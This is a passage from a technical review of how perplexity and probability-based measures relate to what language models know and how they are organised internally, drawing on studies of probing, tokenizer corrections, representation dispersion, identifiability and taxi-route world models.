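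These studies give good reason not to treat a suppressed output as proof that a fact has been erased. They give less evidence about how much of a particular fact remains in the model, or whether the model still uses what remains.

### Tracing facts to the training data

*LUMOS* tests facts that a model learned in ordinary training. It uses OLMo 2, whose developers have published the full training data, so the researchers could search it for the people, places and concepts in each question. They compared entities that appear often with entities that appear exactly once, using four-option questions. The last row of the table comes from a classifier that reads the hidden state for each option and picks the option it scores highest.

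| | 7B, frequent | 7B, once | 32B, frequent | 32B, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers correct (%) | 86.5 | 53.6 | 92.2 | 68.2 |
| Length-normalised probability of the correct answer | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Average probe score for the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Classifier's choices correct (%) | 90.8 | 75.7 | 93.0 | 79.4 |

The paper's summary contrasts the 84% with the 54% to argue that the 7B model encodes rare facts it fails to express. These figures measure different things, as the researchers acknowledge. The 84% is the probe's average score for correct answers, which is hard to interpret without its scores for wrong answers. The classifier is a fairer comparison because it chooses among the same four options as the model. On rare entities, it outperforms the model by 22 points at 7B and 11 at 32B, which supports the paper's claim that the gap narrows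 with scale.

Results on questions about events after the training cutoff suggest that stored facts don't explain all of this advantage. On one set, the 7B model answered 32.9% correctly and the classifier 52.9%. The classifier may have used clues in the options, such as how plausible each one sounds. On a second set, the two were almost equal, at 33.9% and 34.6%. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without options, which probably lowered the models' scores and exaggerates the contrast with facts seen in training.

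Length-normalised probability (inverse perplexity) did not reliably indicate what the models could answer. On academic facts from the training data, the 13B model assigned the correct answer a lower normalised probability on average than the 7B model did (0.30 against 0.63), but it answered more questions correctly (79.8% against 75.5%).

Asking the 7B model to reason first raised the score on one set of unseen questions from 0.28 to 0.53, but accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.7%. The researchers calculated this score over the reasoning as well as the answer. A model tends to assign high probability to text it has just generated, so including the reasoning could raise the average regardless of the answer.

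*LUMOS* also asked the models to judge their own answers, which gives some evidence of whether they treat a fact as true. The 32B model correctly judged 83.8% of its answers about academic facts it had seen, but only 54.8% on one set of unseen questions. However, 83.0% of its answers to the academic questions were right, so it would have scored about as well by calling every answer correct.

Even with the full training data, it is hard to establish whether a model was trained on a given fact. *LUMOS* searches for exact names, so it can miss a fact that appears under another name. A passage that mentions an entity may also omit the fact in question, although the researchers reduced this problem by writing their questions from passages in the training data.

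## Models with similar perplexity and different internal structure

Researchers rely on the common-scale assumption when they infer from a lower perplexity that one model represents its subject better than another. They also assume that how well a model predicts text is linked to how it is organised inside.

### Different tokenizers

Different tokenizers put perplexities on different scales, because dividing a text into more tokens lowers the average surprisal per token. In a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Taylor and McCoy reported that Llama 3's tokenizer divided WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, into 288,768 tokens, while Mixtral's divided it into 328,704, or 13.8% more.

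To put the models on one scale, they divided each model's total surprisal by Llama 3's token count instead of its own. If a model has perplexity $\mathrm{PPL}_B$ over $n_B$ tokens, and the reference tokenizer produces $n_A$ tokens, the corrected perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_B^{\,n_B/n_A}$$

For Mixtral 8x7B, this raises the perplexity from 4.104 to 4.989. The increase of 21.6% is the largest in the comparison, which covers 19 models according to its summary and 18 according to its table of results. Among those 18 models there are 153 pairs, and the correction reverses the order of only four. Two of the four are:

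| Model | Perplexity | Corrected perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.40 | 6.40 |

The choice of tokenizer therefore matters mostly when two models have similar scores.

A simpler remedy is to divide the total surprisal by the number of characters or bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Suppose that two models score the same 20-character text:

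| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 5 |
| Total surprisal (nats) | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Perplexity per token | 4.48 | 4.06 |
| Bits per character | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, even though it assigns the text only about a third of the probability that model A does. Bits per character rank the models correctly.

These corrections still leave out part of a string's probability, because a model could produce the same string from other sequences of tokens, and adding them all up takes a lot of computation. The corrections also don't adjust for differences in training data. Llama 4 Scout uses about 17 billion parameters for each token but had a corrected perplexity of 8.81, worse than the 8.08 of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Taylor and McCoy suspect that Scout's architecture is inefficient. Training on less Wikipedia-like text could also explain the worse score,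 and a test on one dataset can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Confidence and accuracy

Even on a common scale, the model with the lower perplexity may give fewer right answers. Veličković and colleagues worked out how much accuracy a model must gain to justify greater confidence. In their two-answer task, let $L$ be a model's average surprisal. If the probability it gives its preferred answer changes to $c'$, its perplexity stays the same only if its accuracy changes to

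$$a' = \frac{L + \log(1 - c')}{\log(1 - c') - \log c'}$$

| Original accuracy | Original confidence | New confidence | Accuracy that keeps perplexity the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.99 | 91.0% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 76.3% |

The first row shows why being right 90% of the time wasn't enough for a model with 0.99 confidence in the earlier example. In the second row, the original model's confidence is too low, so a more confident model could be right only 80% of the time and still have lower perplexity.

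For a given accuracy, perplexity in this task is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Veličković and colleagues regard perplexity's mismatch with accuracy as a flaw. It is a flaw if the user cares only about the model's top answer, but a user who needs trustworthy probabilities has good reason to prefer the less accurate model in the first row.

To see how often the two measures conflict in practice, the researchers trained a transformer to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On strings of the length used in training (up to 16 bits), copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.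 This was one training run on a task chosen because transformers have difficulty extending it to longer inputs, so it shows that choosing a model by perplexity can give the wrong one on unfamiliar data, but not how often this happens.

Their proof that averaging can hide a wrong bit in a copied string has narrower assumptions. It applies to transformers that read from left to right and encode position in a "compact" way, as most current methods do, including the widely used RoPE. The model must always output its most probable token, and it must be able to copy some string correctly however long that string gets. The proof shows that some wrong copies barely raise perplexity, but not that such copies are common.

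### The spread of hidden states

Some evidence suggests that perplexity does reflect how a model is organised inside. In *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Li, Li and colleagues measured how widely a model's hidden states are spread. Their measure, dispersion, is the average cosine distance between pairs of hidden states. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

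In one study, researchers ran 100,000 text segments of 512 tokens through each of several language models and grouped the segments by perplexity. The final-layer hidden states were more spread out in groups with lower perplexity. This pattern held for Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen models on encyclopedia articles, news and medical papers. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, the pattern was unclear in early layers and grew stronger in deeper ones.

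This main result compares texts within a model, although the paper's summary describes it as a difference between models. The result may have a simple cause. A model predicts a particular word confidently only when its hidden state has a much larger dot product with that word's row of the output matrix than with the other rows, so confident predictions of different words require hidden states that point in different directions.

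Li and colleagues also compared the same Llama model at different points in training, using 500 groups of 100 contexts that all lead into the same ten-word phrase. As the training loss fell, hidden states moved apart within and between groups. Adding a term to the training objective that pushes hidden states apart also lowered perplexity, which suggests that the spread partly causes better prediction. To choose between finished models, they used a related measure computed from rows of the output matrix. It ranked nine Qwen models in the same order as their accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. They recommend it only for a rough first screening, within one model family and with one tokenizer.

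Dispersion describes the overall shape of the hidden states, so it can't show whether a model represents a particular concept. Suppose four statements have hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The dispersion is 1.33 whichever statements are true. A linear probe can separate true from false by adding the two numbers if only the first two statements are true, but no linear probe can do so if only the first and third are true.

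Dispersion can change without any change in the predictions. The hidden states (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine distance of 1. If we multiply the first number in every hidden state by 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine distance of only 0.02. If we also divide the first number in every row of the output matrix by 10, every logit and probability stays the same. Trained models therefore show a link between dispersion and perplexity that the mathematics of prediction doesn't require.

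### Identical and nearly identical predictions

How far two models can differ inside while making the same predictions is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the predictions determine the hidden states. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from an established theorem about the final layer. Take two models with the same vocabulary and the same number $d$ of numbers in the final hidden state. Let $h$ and $h'$ be their final hidden states for the same text, and $u$ and $u'$ the rows of their output matrices. If the models always give every token the same probability, then for any two tokens $a$ and $b$

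$$(u_a - u_b) \cdot h = (u'_a - u'_b) \cdot h'$$

With $d$ suitable pairs of tokens, there are enough equations to calculate $h$ from $h'$. The result is

$$h = A h'$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the same for every text. The theorem has a further condition, called diversity. The hidden states must vary in all $d$ dimensions, and so must the differences between output rows. This is easy to satisfy in a language model, which has far more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its hidden state.

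Under these conditions, a linear probe can decode the same concepts from the final layers of two models that make identical predictions, because any weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ is also a weighted sum of the numbers in $h'$. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers.

Real models never make identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar hidden states. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average extra surprisal from predicting one model's output with the other model's probabilities. In their construction, the hidden states form a cluster for each correct token, near that token's row in the output matrix. A second model rearranges the clusters and rows together, so that each token has different neighbours. Lengthening the rows makes both models more certain of the correct token, so the KL divergence shrinks towards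 zero while the hidden states stay as different as before.

In a simulation, the divergence between the two models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as the rows grew from length 3 to length 18. At length 18, if one model had generated the text, the other's perplexity on it would be only 0.01% higher. The similarity between their hidden states never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that one model's hidden states are a linear transformation of the other's.

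Two models can have a small KL divergence and different internal structure because very small probabilities hardly affect the divergence. If one model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two, the divergence is 0.0018 nats, but the models rank the two unlikely tokens in opposite order. The positions of hidden states relative to the rows of the output matrix depend on the relative probabilities of unlikely tokens as much as on which token is most likely.

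Similar perplexity is a much weaker condition than a small KL divergence, since two models can have the same average surprisal and make different predictions throughout. Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice on the same ten categories, using a final hidden state of only two numbers. The losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence was about 1.1 nats and the similarity of the hidden states was only 0.55. The cluster for trucks lay between the clusters for automobiles and ships in one classifier, and between those for automobiles and horses in the other.

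A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a measure of closeness that does guarantee similar hidden states. It is the typical size of the difference between the two models' logits, which counts unlikely tokens as much as likely ones. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no token's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$:

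$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, and even a divergence of 0.0001 nats guarantees almost nothing.

The researchers also tested this by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified images of birds and encoded an attribute of each image, such as the colour of the crest, in a form a linear probe could read. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as their teachers, but a probe on their hidden states identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 3% expected from guessing. When one group of students learned to match the teacher's logits, the probe's accuracy was within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the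 teacher.

The experiment clearly shows that a student can match its teacher's accuracy while losing a concept that the teacher encodes. It is weaker evidence about models with nearly identical probabilities, because the students trained on logits also had the lower KL divergence. These were image classifiers with ten numbers in the final hidden state. Large language models may differ less, since the 2025 study found that wider networks learned more similar hidden states. However, that study tested only small networks on artificial data.

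### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found a similar gap between exact and nearly exact prediction in a task whose correct internal structure is known. They trained transformers on routes between the pickup and dropoff points of New York taxi rides. Each route began with codes for the origin and destination, followed by a list of directions such as "east" and "north". The underlying map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

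A model that identifies exactly which turns are legal after every possible route through a city has recovered the city's street map, but being right nearly all the time guarantees much less. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability does not represent the state of the board, yet on a board with 1,000 rows its choice is legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its perplexity of 7 is also close to the best possible.

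A better test uses longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination allow exactly the same continuations. The researchers checked whether a model accepted the same continuations after both routes, counting a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 0.01. They compared models trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes with varied street lengths (to imitate traffic), and on random walks through the streets.

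| Training routes | Most probable next turn is legal (%) | Probe identifies the intersection (%) | Same continuations after two routes (%) | Valid routes with 10% random detours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 8 |
| Shortest, varied | 100 | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The three models have similar scores in the first column, even though they behave very differently when forced off their route. The probe is little better at distinguishing them. It finds the current intersection in the hidden states of all three, but the models often fail to use that location consistently when they predict what can follow.

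Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes, keeping the real intersections and adding whatever streets the routes required. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real one.

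A model trained only on shortest routes was given no examples of a driver recovering from a wrong turn, so it might fail on detours even if it had learned the streets. This explanation doesn't apply to the test with two routes, because the best way onward depends only on the current intersection and the destination.

The study doesn't compare the models' perplexities, and the next-turn test uses only the top prediction. Its better tests also use only the models' outputs. They show that comparing continuations over many steps reveals more about a model's structure from its probabilities than averaging its success at one step.

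### Text in different orders

Two models can also learn the same text in different orders. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the order shouldn't affect perplexity, because the chain rule of probability gives a string the same total probability whichever token comes first. For a text of two tokens, "New York", a forward model might calculate

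$$P(\text{New})\, P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) = 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.003$$

and a backward model

$$P(\text{York})\, P(\text{New} \mid \text{York}) = 0.004 \times 0.75 = 0.003$$

Both models have a perplexity of 18.3. For a fair comparison, they must use the same tokenizer, and each text must begin with a start marker so that the models also predict its first token. Luo and colleagues found that several earlier studies did not meet one of these requirements.

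Luo and colleagues trained 27 GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers, in three sizes and from three random starting points each. A third were trained on the text forwards, a third backwards and a third in a fixed scrambled order. The forward and backward models' perplexities on individual texts correlated above 0.99, but the forward models did slightly better, and their advantage grew with size. The scrambled models did far worse. A perfectly learned distribution would give a text the same perplexity in any order, so when two models trained in different orders disagree, at least one has learned an imperfect distribution. Luo and colleagues trace the differences to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on other tokens, because trained models favoured nearby tokens and those at the far end of the context, while scrambling puts related words at arbitrary distances.

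Forward and backward models also did about equally well at telling real neuroscience results from altered ones, but their hidden states for the same text became less alike in deeper layers. Much of this difference is unavoidable, so the models are a less direct example of similar perplexity with different internal structure than they seem. At "York", a forward model predicts what comes after the name, while a backward model predicts "New". The identifiability theorem doesn't apply to them, because they predict different tokens from different contexts even when they agree on the probability of the whole text. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two forward models trained from different starting points.
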